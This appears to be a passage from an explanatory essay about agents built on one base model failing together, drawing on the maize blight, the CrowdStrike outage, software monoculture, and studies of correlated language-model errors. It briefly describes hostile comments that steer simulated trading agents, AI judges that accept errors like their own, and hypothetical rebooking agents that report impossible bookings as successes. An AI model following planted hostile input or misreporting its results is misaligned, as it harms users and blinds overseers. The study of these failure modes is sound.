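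Crops and agents also differ in how quickly people can replace them. The blight took about six months to travel from Florida to Minnesota, but the delay did little to help Corn Belt farmers, who had already planted. An AI provider can replace a model much faster, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but not fast enough if all the agents encounter the trigger within an hour.

A fungus also differs from a blackout because it can evolve. In a field of one variety, it has only one kind of plant to overcome, and any strain that succeeds has a huge supply of hosts. *Comparative genomics of host-specialized populations of Corynespora cassiicola causing target spot epidemics* gives the rise of race T as an example of farming methods driving such a change. Once farmers stopped planting Texas cytoplasm, race O became dominant again. Monoculture therefore made race T more common as well as more destructive. Putting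 more agents on one base model makes a blackout more damaging but not more frequent.

Widespread use of one model could make attacks more frequent, because attackers have good reason to study the most common model. Suppose one model runs 55 percent of all agents and nine others run 5 percent each. An accident that affects one of the ten models at random hits 10 percent of agents on average. An attacker who can break any of them with the same effort would pick the most common one and reach 55 percent. Against attackers, the share of agents running on the most common model matters more than the number of models. Unlike a fungus, an attacker may choose a less common model because its agents control something valuable.

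Repairs may not last against an opponent that adapts. In Asia, breeders gave rice a gene that protected it from the brown planthopper, an insect pest. When the insects adapted, breeders released varieties with a second gene and later a third, but new types of planthopper soon evolved each time. The varieties were otherwise closely related and farmers planted them over vast areas, so each new type had plenty of rice it could eat. A provider that patches a popular model after an attack faces a similar problem, because most agents still use the patched model.

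## What do failures of widely used software show?

Software resembles AI agents more closely than maize does, because a company can change every copy of a program within minutes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It later published a detailed account of the error, so this case involves less guesswork than the robotaxi stoppages.

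### The unused 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Between new versions of the program, CrowdStrike sends out small files of rules so that the sensor can detect new methods of attack. Each rule is a list of patterns, which the sensor compares with a list of facts about the computer's activity.

Version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. In its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike explains that the definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look for the missing one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the dates:

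| 2024 | What CrowdStrike did | Field 21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Released sensor version 7.11 | Wildcard in all the tests | No fault found |
| 5 March | Ran a stress test, then released the first rule | Wildcard | Worked |
| 8–24 April | Released three more rules | Wildcard | Worked |
| 19 July | Released two more rules | A specific pattern in one of them | Crash |

To apply the July rule, the sensor had to read a 21st value. The code didn't check how long the list was, so the sensor read past the end of it, at an invalid memory address. An ordinary program would have crashed alone, but part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

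CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type with 12 automated cases, all with a wildcard in the last field. Microsoft's certification tests used whichever rule files were current at the time, so they couldn't expose the fault before July either. Another program, the Content Validator, checked every rule before release, but it relied on the definition that wrongly specified 21 values. That error led the validator to approve the July rule and the sensor to crash on it. A check is of little use if it depends on the mistake it should catch, which is also a problem when copies of a model review one another.

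CrowdStrike lists the successful releases in March and April among its reasons for trusting the July rules. Those releases provided no evidence about field 21, no matter how many computers received them. By July, the flaw had been in the sensor for almost five months.

The preliminary review attributes the crash mostly to the validator. The full analysis, published 13 days later, lists six problems, and fixing almost any of them beforehand would have prevented the crash. Several fixes were simple. On the day of the failure, CrowdStrike wrote a check that counts the fields, and six days later it added the missing check on the length of the list.

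### Why repair took days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows computers running version 7.11 or later of its software crashed if they received the file during those 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected. The early failures protected Windows computers that came online only after 05:27, because the file had been withdrawn by then.

In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimates that the 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was much wider than that figure suggests because large organisations with critical services use CrowdStrike. The number of important services that depend on the shared part matters most, and a count of machines doesn't show it, just as a count of maize varieties didn't show how many shared Texas cytoplasm.

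Withdrawing the faulty file didn't repair the computers that already had it on disk. The sensor starts early when a computer boots, to catch malware that also starts early, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* warns that some machines might crash again before they could download the corrected file. On those machines, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to do this by hand on each machine unless they could automate it.

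The worked example earlier assumed that a repair reaches every agent once it is ready. Here the failure cut the affected computers off from the repair, and the number of people who could visit a machine limited the speed of recovery. IT staff were overloaded in the same way as the remote operators discussed earlier. Microsoft observed that cloud and virtual machines were among the quickest to recover, and that organisations with recent restore points also recovered faster.

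CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was over 97 percent of its level before the update by the evening of 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release. The remaining gap was then about the size of the normal week-to-week variation, which is about 1 percent. Because these percentages include computers that never crashed, they overstate how quickly the crashed ones recovered. If half of all sensors had crashed, for example, 97 percent online would mean that about 6 percent of the crashed machines were still down.

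### What staged rollout can catch

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The rule files bypassed both precautions, so even customers who ran older versions received the July file along with everybody else.

CrowdStrike had a reason to send the rules to all its customers at once, since a slow rollout leaves most of them unprotected for longer. But the July rules were meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests that they were urgent. A delay of a few hours would probably have done very little harm. If the file had gone to 1 percent of customers first, roughly 85,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

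CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages as well. A new file goes to a small group, and the company watches for crashes, false alarms and slow performance before it widens the release. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files. CrowdStrike also tests every field with a specific pattern and runs each new rule through the part of the sensor that failed. It hired two outside firms to review its code.

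Microsoft has pushed other security companies in the same direction. It discussed safer releases with them at a summit in September 2024. Two months later, Microsoft (2024) announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators repair a computer remotely even if it can't start. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) reports that companies in its partner programme for security products must now release updates to successive groups of computers and monitor the results. Microsoft's listed measures also include moving security products out of the kernel so that a faulty one is less likely to crash Windows.

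These changes address both the faulty release and the slow recovery, but a staged rollout exposes only the flaws that show up during the rollout. Sensor version 7.11 had a staged rollout in February, and its flaw went unnoticed because no rule yet used field 21. A staged rollout would have caught the July file, which crashed computers almost immediately, but not the Zune's leap-year bug or a robotaxi's behaviour in a large blackout. Likewise, a developer who releases a new base model in stages learns only how it behaves in that month's ordinary conditions.

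### The argument against a dominant operating system

Security specialists argued about software monoculture long before CrowdStrike's failure. The best-known warning was *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). Microsoft Windows then made up 94 percent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States, and worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) had recently spread through millions of Windows machines.

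Geer and colleagues argue that an attack can threaten a whole society by hitting a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or by spreading uncontrollably from machine to machine. Governments can afford to guard a few unique targets, but not millions of ordinary computers whose owners know little about security. If nearly all of these computers run the same system, a worm that can infect one can probably infect the next.

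A backup computer protects against random faults, since it and the main machine are unlikely to break at the same time, but not against an attack that can reach both and exploits a flaw they share. Geer and colleagues therefore want governments to diversify, and propose that no operating system should run on more than 50 percent of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

Geer and colleagues claim that this 50% cap on any one operating system would make the risk of monoculture moot, which seems too optimistic. Suppose each infected computer would infect ten others if every computer ran the same system. With half as many susceptible machines, it would still infect about five, and the worm would need nine rounds of infection instead of six to reach a million computers. The cap would limit the eventual damage to half the machines, but only if the worm worked on only one system.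 Geer and colleagues note that the Nimda worm could use any of five separate vulnerabilities. A determined attacker could combine flaws from two operating systems in the same way.

The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had spent years warning against Microsoft's monopoly, although it says that the specialists reached their conclusions independently. Much of the report concerns competition policy, and one of its central numbers is an assumption that Windows has 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. The assumption rests on two claims, that Windows has four to six times as much code and that complexity grows with the square of code size. The argument about identical machines would apply to a well-made product too, so it doesn't depend on this estimate.

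Popular products attract attackers and help infections spread, an extra risk that the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) calls the "monoculture penalty". Buyers have little reason to consider how their choice affects everyone else's risk. *Genetic Diversity and Interdependent Crop Choices in Agriculture* (Heal, Walker and colleagues, 2002) makes this argument about farmers, whose individual decisions may leave a region with too little diversity. A company choosing the most popular base model for its agents is in much the same position.

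### When identical computers are safer

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, argue that the usual view of monoculture is too simple, and that running identical software is a sensible defence when combined with automated diversity. The idea came out of a workshop they held in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Their findings are in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008).

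Their argument depends on what the attacker exploits:

| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical computers | Effect of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how somebody set up a machine | Helps, because experts can prepare one safe setup | Hurts, because every machine needs its own careful setup |
| Technology | Errors in the program itself | Hurts, because one method works everywhere | Helps, because a method works on fewer machines |
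| Trust | Machines that trust one another too readily | Gives the attacker fewer kinds of machine to try | Hurts, because the weakest machine gives access to the rest |

The last row is the least intuitive. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a way into any particular kind of computer, and an office uses ten kinds with unrelated flaws, the chance of getting into at least one is 65 percent. From there, the attacker can exploit the trust between machines to reach the others. Diversity helps when the harm depends on how many machines fail together, but it increases the risk when one failure is enough to cause the harm. Both situations could arise with AI agents. When agents' mistakes strand travellers, the harm grows with the number of people stranded, but when a single agent leaks a customer database, that one failure does most of the damage.

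Birman and Schneider expect attackers to adapt. Once a standard setup removes the easy configuration mistakes, attackers will turn to errors in the programs, where a monoculture is weakest. They propose automated diversity. For example, Windows Vista placed parts of the operating system at random positions in memory each time it started, so an attack that relied on a particular position would fail on most machines. Users saw no difference, and the Air Force could still buy and manage one product.

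This defence works only with some probability, and it usually turns a break-in into a crash. That trade suits a system that holds secret documents but not one that must keep running during combat, as Schneider acknowledges. The defence also makes programs harder to debug, because copies no longer behave identically at the lowest level. It doesn't protect against flaws in a shared standard, so two browsers with entirely different code can both be vulnerable if the rules they follow are unsafe.

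The case for identical configurations rests partly on the participants' belief that configuration mistakes were the main source of attacks. They had no data on this and suggested that the National Security Agency could check. They also had no accepted way to measure how diverse a collection of computers was, which makes it hard to say how much protection a given mixture provides.

The cost of running a second system supports the same conclusion as the configuration argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier (2010) criticises the monoculture argument even though he helped write the 2003 report. He thinks one operating system run by experts is far safer than two run by less skilled staff. He also points out that diversity in nature protects through hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes, and that "two is little better than one". An organisation that runs a second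 system pays most of the cost of diversity and may get little of the benefit.

### Repairs for everyone

Another advantage of a widely used program is that one customer's bug report can lead to a repair for everybody, at least while customers meet its bugs at different times. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose automating this process. Copies of a program would monitor themselves for flaws and attacks, and a copy that detected one would notify the rest. A larger community could divide the monitoring among more members. Keromytis also spoke about automated diversity at the Air Force workshop, so he evidently thought both approaches were worth pursuing.

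A repair also has to reach the people who need it. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, a patch for the flaw had been available for six months, according to Geer and colleagues. Many home users didn't know how to install patches, and operators of critical systems feared that an untested patch would break something. Microsoft issued 39 patches in the first eight and a half months of that year, so even careful users struggled to keep up.

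CrowdStrike's rule files reached every connected customer within minutes. That speed avoided the slow patching that had left computers open to Slammer, but it is also why the faulty file did so much damage. Staged rollout gives up some of the speed, but a developer could vary the pace, sending an urgent repair to everyone within the hour and letting an optional improvement take a week.

### Which side does the 2024 failure support?

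The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, so it can't settle an argument about attacks. No attacker targeted CrowdStrike for its popularity, and no crashed computer infected another. The failure therefore provides no evidence about how often attackers target common products, and little about whether mixing operating systems would slow a worm. Anyone weighing the harms and benefits would also need to know how many attacks the same rule files had stopped in earlier years, and the failure doesn't show that.

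It does support Geer and colleagues on redundancy. A backup server with the same sensor would have crashed along with the main one, while a backup running Linux or another company's security product would have kept working. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that participants at the 2024 summit agreed that customers benefit from a choice of security products. The participants included companies that sell these products, so their agreement is unsurprising, but they were probably right.

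The proposed cap would not have helped, though. Geer and colleagues were worried about operating systems, and the shared flaw was in an additional program on less than 1 percent of Windows machines. A rule that limits one layer of software can easily miss concentration in another. For AI agents, a regulator might count base models and overlook a tool or data feed that agents built on all of them use.

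Automated diversity would not have prevented the crash either. Moving a program around in memory leaves its logic unchanged, so every copy would still have had 21 fields and only 20 values. The technique turns break-ins into crashes, which would not have helped here because the crash itself was the harm. Programs written by separate teams can differ in their logic too, and researchers have run experiments to measure how much they do.

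On balance, the failure is good evidence for the danger that Geer and colleagues described but weak evidence for their remedy. The changes that followed mostly kept CrowdStrike's customers on the same product and staggered their updates. For a few hours, some computers run the new file while the rest run the old one, which provides temporary diversity without a second supplier. Staggering seems the better choice when the trigger comes from the provider, but a trigger from outside calls for products that really differ or a better fallback.

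### Crops, software and AI agents

The next table compares the maize blight with CrowdStrike's failure, the worms of the early 2000s, and AI agents that share a base model.

| | Crops | Software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | A gene in the cytoplasm of most US maize | Program code, rule files and settings | Model weights, and often fallbacks, tools and data sources |
| What triggers failure | A new form of a fungus, helped by warm, wet weather | An update, a date or an attack | Any of these, or an unfamiliar situation such as a city-wide blackout |
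| Whether it spreads | Yes, from plant to plant | Worms do, but the CrowdStrike crash did not | Not necessarily, though messages or blocked traffic can spread it |
| What warning precedes it | Yellow leaf blight in 1968, two years earlier | None for CrowdStrike's customers; a patch six months before Slammer | Often none, and small versions of the event may be falsely reassuring |
| How fast repair reaches all | About two growing seasons | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, nearly 11 days to restore about 99 percent of sensors | About a day to restore an earlier model, as with GPT-4o, but longer to undo harmful actions |
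| Reserve of alternatives | Fertile lines with normal cytoplasm, but too little seed at first | Earlier files, backups, other operating systems and security products | Earlier versions and other providers' models, which may have the same flaw |

Providers can repair many AI agents faster than CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers, because the agents run on the providers' servers and nobody has to visit a machine to replace the model. Cars and other devices that hold their own copy of the model don't have this advantage. Changing the model also won't recover a payment that an agent has already sent.

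The main difference is that an agent's failure can be harder to notice. Software can produce wrong answers unnoticed, but widely used software usually fails visibly. A crashed computer shows an error screen and disappears from the network, which helps explain how CrowdStrike could identify and withdraw the file in 78 minutes. An agent may keep acting wrongly while appearing to work. The rebooking agents in the snowstorm would report every impossible connection as a successful booking, and the company's monitoring would show a busy system working normally.

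Staged rollout also works less well against mistakes that don't cause crashes. Suppose a developer gives an update to 1 percent of 10,000 agents on Monday, 10 percent on Tuesday and all of them on Wednesday. If the update makes agents crash, the developer will probably notice on Monday, after at most 100 have failed. If it makes them book impossible connections for Thursday's flights, the first complaints may arrive after all 10,000 agents have the update. To catch the mistake on Monday, the developer would have to check whether the bookings were possible, rather than whether the agents were still running.

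## How similarly do agents on the same or similar models fail?

Nobody can list the flaws in a language model's weights the way a seed firm could test a maize line for Texas cytoplasm, or the way CrowdStrike could have counted the fields in its rules with a short check. Researchers instead give several models the same tasks and compare their mistakes. This shows how much the mistakes overlap but not why, since models with little in common can all get a hard question wrong.

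### Why unrelated programs fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem with conventional software too. They can make a critical program, such as flight-control software, more reliable by having several teams write it separately and letting the versions vote on each result. This works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the versions usually won't fail independently, even if the teams never talk to one another.

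For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of programs that would fail on it, out of all the programs that teams might write. If we pick two programs at random and give both the same input, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs meet in use gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = *p*² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average of θ, or one program's overall failure rate. The second step follows from the definition of variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally likely to defeat them.

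Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if the coins were independent.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of a test wrong, and most of their mistakes fall on a few hard questions:

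| Questions | Share of the test | Each model fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

If the two models failed independently across all the questions, they would both fail on 1 percent of them, but they both fail on 3.25 percent. The failure correlation ρ is 0.25, even though the models fail independently within each group of questions.

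Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs, where a few difficult inputs would make up to 10 percent of all programs fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions voting would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the difficult inputs taken into account, it takes 17 versions to reach that rate. Eckhardt and Lee chose these failure rates for illustration, because they had no data on how the share of programs that fail varies from input to input in practice.

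Eckhardt and Lee's programs all receive the same input at once, so the formula describes agents under common exposure, not scattered exposure.

θ counts how many programs fail on an input, whatever the reason. Some inputs are hard in the ordinary sense, while others defeat programs because their authors learned the same bad habit. The difference doesn't matter to a stranded traveller, but it does matter to the developer. If a task is too hard for any current model, the agent should stop or ask a human. If the trouble is a habit that only some models have, another model may cope.

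### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results and a set of résumés that models rated for fit to job descriptions.

| Dataset | Models | Items | Similarity of errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% same wrong answer | 13% |
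| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% same wrong answer | 33% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 pairs of résumé and job | Correlation of about 0.65 | 0 |

For the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random. For the résumés, they subtracted a human's rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. This probably overstates the similarity somewhat, because an unusually harsh human rating makes every model look too generous.

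Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than pairs from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset that recorded it. In the résumé data, the effect of a shared company was not clearly different from zero.

More accurate models also agreed with each other more often. In the regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 5 points more often than an average pair on Hugging Face, and 13.5 points more often on Helm. On Helm, at least, accuracy mattered much more than whether the models came from the same company.

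Models sold under different company names can also fail alike, as maize hybrids with different names did in 1970. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

This measure differs from the failure correlation ρ because it ignores how often two models fail on the same question. Two models could always fail together but give different wrong answers, or rarely fail together but give the same wrong answer whenever they do. Which measure is more relevant depends on the harm. A traveller is stranded whichever impossible connection the agent books, so how often agents fail together matters more. In a market, it matters more whether traders make the same mistake, because different mistakes partly cancel out while shared ones move the price.

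The accuracy effect may also have a less worrying explanation. Kim and colleagues concede that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, so better models may prefer them. A model that can rule out the implausible options has fewer wrong answers left to choose from.

Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect. Suppose the key to a four-option test is wrong for 2 percent of the questions, and the models' own mistakes are random and independent. Two models that know 70 percent of the answers would agree on about 38 percent of the questions that both are marked wrong on. Two that know 95 percent would agree on about 87 percent, because both would have answered most of those questions correctly. Their real mistakes would be no more similar than those of the weaker pair.

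Kim and colleagues also simulated how this similarity would affect job applicants if every firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If all the firms used one model with identical rankings, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. The different models therefore ranked applicants much more alike than chance would produce, but far less alike than copies of one model would.

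### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a more elaborate measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

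CAPA stands for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a four-option test correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, CAPA is 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

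Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with others in its group, and they excluded pairs from the same developer because a company may build one model from another. More capable models had higher CAPA scores on both question sets, and the trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions.

The study also found that this similarity affects how models judge one another's work. A judge with no answer key tends to accept mistakes that it would have made itself. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the Llama model scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing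 for the models' accuracy. So a company that has one agent check another can't assume the checker is independent just because a different developer made it.

### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

CAPA adjusts for each model's average accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between questions. Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that unrelated models would usually have a positive score if some questions were harder than others. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of the upward trend.

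An unreviewed working paper gives difficulty a much larger role. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, published by the website Future Shock, drew on existing results for 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA score was 0.498. He then used a standard formula from educational testing to predict each model's chance of answering each question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *b*))),

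where *s* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between two models' failures was −0.018, or practically nothing. Zinner concludes that most of the overlap is consistent with shared difficulty.

The two numbers come from different measures, so the fall from 0.498 to −0.018 doesn't give the exact share that difficulty explains. The comparison also covers only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs, about 4 percent, because the rest had too few results in common.

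More seriously, the formula estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model treats two airports in one city as the same place, the formula rates the question as very hard, even though any travel agent could answer it. The adjustment then removes from the measured similarity the kind of shared flaw that could strand thousands of travellers. It leaves only the similarity that some pairs have beyond what all the models share. Human ratings of difficulty would help separate questions that are hard in general from those that only language models get wrong.

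Zinner and Goel et al. may both be right, since difficulty could explain most of the overlap in failures while the rest still grows with capability. When Zinner gave 1,500 new questions to ten models, the failures of models from different families still had a dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) after he adjusted for difficulty. If this number behaves like ρ, 10,000 agents would count as only about 15 independent ones, so even a small dependence could matter in a large population.

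### What happens when every model gets the same bad input?

A second working paper, Zinner's *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), tests common exposure more directly. Zinner gave eight systems tasks that contained a deliberate error, such as a corrupted record, and asked them to find and repair it. He prepared a pool of possible errors for each task. In one condition all eight systems received the same error, and in the other each received one drawn at random from the pool.

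| Result over 1,677 tasks | Separate errors | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of systems that failed | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| Tasks on which at least half the systems failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| Tasks on which all eight failed | 4.59% (77 tasks) | 6.98% (117 tasks) |

The average barely changed, but all the systems failed together about 50% more often. Sharing the error didn't make every kind of joint failure more common, since the proportion of tasks on which at least half the systems failed fell slightly.

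In the first column, all eight systems failed on 77 tasks, even though each drew its own error. If they had failed independently at the average rate, they would all have failed on at most about 25. Sharing the task therefore seems to have contributed at least as much to joint failure as sharing the error did.

These results need some caution because the study did not meet its own criterion for confirming its main result. Zinner weighted the tasks differently from the plan and skipped a check that he should have made before collecting the data. The study would have failed that check. He made the comparisons in the table after the planned analysis. A system also counted as failing if it gave the right final answer but not the exact repair that the instructions required, which may explain why the failure rates are so high.

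The earlier Zinner paper suggests that joint failure depends on the kind of input. Results from a recent group of six systems showed no clear change in joint failure when all six received the same wrong but recoverable evidence. Severely conflicting instructions, however, made joint failure 4.3 times as common. Zinner presents this as a stress test and doesn't claim that such conflicts are common in practice. Still, the results suggest that mild shared errors may be a poor guide to severe ones.

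### Traders on the same model

Markets are useful for studying shared mistakes because a trader can be slightly or badly wrong, and everyone's orders affect one price. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross and colleagues first asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations, which differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's answers over five runs and removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, because buying an underpriced asset is sensible. They then measured how closely the rest of each model's trading varied with that of every other model.

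Pairs of more capable models made more strongly correlated trading decisions. Capability, measured by general tests unrelated to trading, explained 47.5 or 58 percent of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the test. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference.

The variance of a single model's remaining decisions was 0.021. Averaging over more models could reduce it only to 0.010, because their decisions are correlated. This implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. Individual agents would probably be less correlated, because each model's decisions were averaged over five runs, which removes some of the randomness that makes agents differ.

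Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so a single unusual model could affect the result considerably. The provider finding is even less certain. The paper lists two models each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so at most four pairs shared a provider, too few to rule out an effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues found among hundreds of models. The models also ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the trend could come from weak models making erratic decisions.

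The researchers then built a simulated market for one asset. Its true value began at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model and others bought and sold at random. Each round, the price changed by

δ × (units bought − units sold) / (number of traders),

where δ sets how strongly orders move the price. The language-model traders received a noisy estimate of the true value.

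With this information, the agents kept the price closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. This happened with all three models tested, so acting alike is an advantage when the shared judgement is right. The most aggressive trader did best. In a market of only Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite traders, the price was off by $1.33 on average, compared with $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which placed smaller orders for the same gap between price and value.

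In another test, every trader read the same eight comments each round. When these were a mix of ordinary market remarks, the traders still did better than random ones. When all eight falsely claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average error at full participation rose to five to seven times the baseline. For example, if the true value rose to $120 while the price was still near $100, a trader who believed the comments would value the asset at less than $100 and sell.

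With the ordinary comments, every order by a language-model trader pushed the price in the right direction. With the false ones, 68 percent of Gemini's orders did, compared with 54 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42 percent of those from Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

The size of this effect probably reflects the test's design more than how real markets behave. The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the test partly measured whether the models would follow a bad instruction. This made it more like an attack with a hostile input than an ordinary false news story. The random traders were unaffected because they can't read comments, but human traders might have been fooled too. The researchers repeated each condition only three times, compared with five in the first simulation. Real markets also have many assets and participants who learn.

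The simulation also can't show how much of the damage came from using copies of one model, because the researchers never ran a market with several different models. According to their theory, comments that everyone reads would cause shared errors whichever models the traders used.

### Many copies of one model

Most of these studies compare different models, while the rebooking agents and robotaxis described earlier are copies of one model. Copies may still fail separately if their instructions and tools differ. They may also do so because most language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

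*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of different instructions. The researchers had several models write programs using varied prompts and programming languages, then checked which inputs made each program fail. On their scale, 0 means the failures overlap as much as they would if the programs failed independently, and positive numbers mean more overlap.

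Programs by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs. Changing the prompt made very little difference, and every pair of prompting methods scored between 1.98 and 2.08. Changing the programming language helped somewhat, particularly when one of the two languages was Python. Changing the model had the most varied effect, with scores ranging from 0.80 for the least similar pair to 2.40 for the most similar. If agents resemble this code, a customer's own instructions won't do much to protect the customer from a flaw in the base model.

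In this study, stronger models failed in more distinct ways, the opposite of the results on multiple-choice questions and trading. The tasks may explain the difference. A strong model that misses a multiple-choice question often has only one tempting wrong answer, but a program can go wrong in many ways. Until somebody tests the same models on both kinds of task, it is too early to say that stronger models generally fail more alike.

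Random sampling seems more effective than varied prompts, at least for some tasks. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), one model repeatedly attempted contest mathematics problems. At a high temperature, its wrong answers were spread over many values. Adding varied prompts didn't help and slightly lowered its score.

However, attempts that give different wrong answers can still all fail on the same problem, so these results don't mean that the attempts failed independently. Varied wrong answers do help if the attempts vote, because the correct answer can then win with only a few votes. *Model Capability Dominates* reports an average correlation of about −0.35 between attempts, but this can't be the ordinary failure correlation. Repeated attempts with the same prompt are independent draws for each problem, so by Eckhardt and Lee's formula their correlation across problems can't be below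 zero. The negative value probably comes from how the paper estimates it.

The studies of single models that Kim and colleagues review also give less reason to expect randomness to make a model's outputs vary. In one, Wu and others found that code written by one model varied less than the code in its training data, and that changing the temperature or the prompt didn't solve this.

Safety tests show that copies of a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested the small model Gemma-3N-E4B-it on the same prompts many times. The model failed in about 5.5 percent of responses at temperature 0, the least random setting, and more often at higher temperatures.

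An average like this can describe very different populations. Suppose two models each fail in 5.5 percent of responses to 1,000 prompts, and then one of those prompts reaches 10,000 copies at once:

| | Pattern of failure in the test | Copies that fail on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Always fails on 55 prompts and never on the others | None or 10,000 |
| Model B | Fails 5.5% of the time on every prompt | About 550 |

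The difference is visible only if testers report how often the model fails on each prompt. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, and the fact that some agents stayed out of the Hugging Face attack is further evidence of this.

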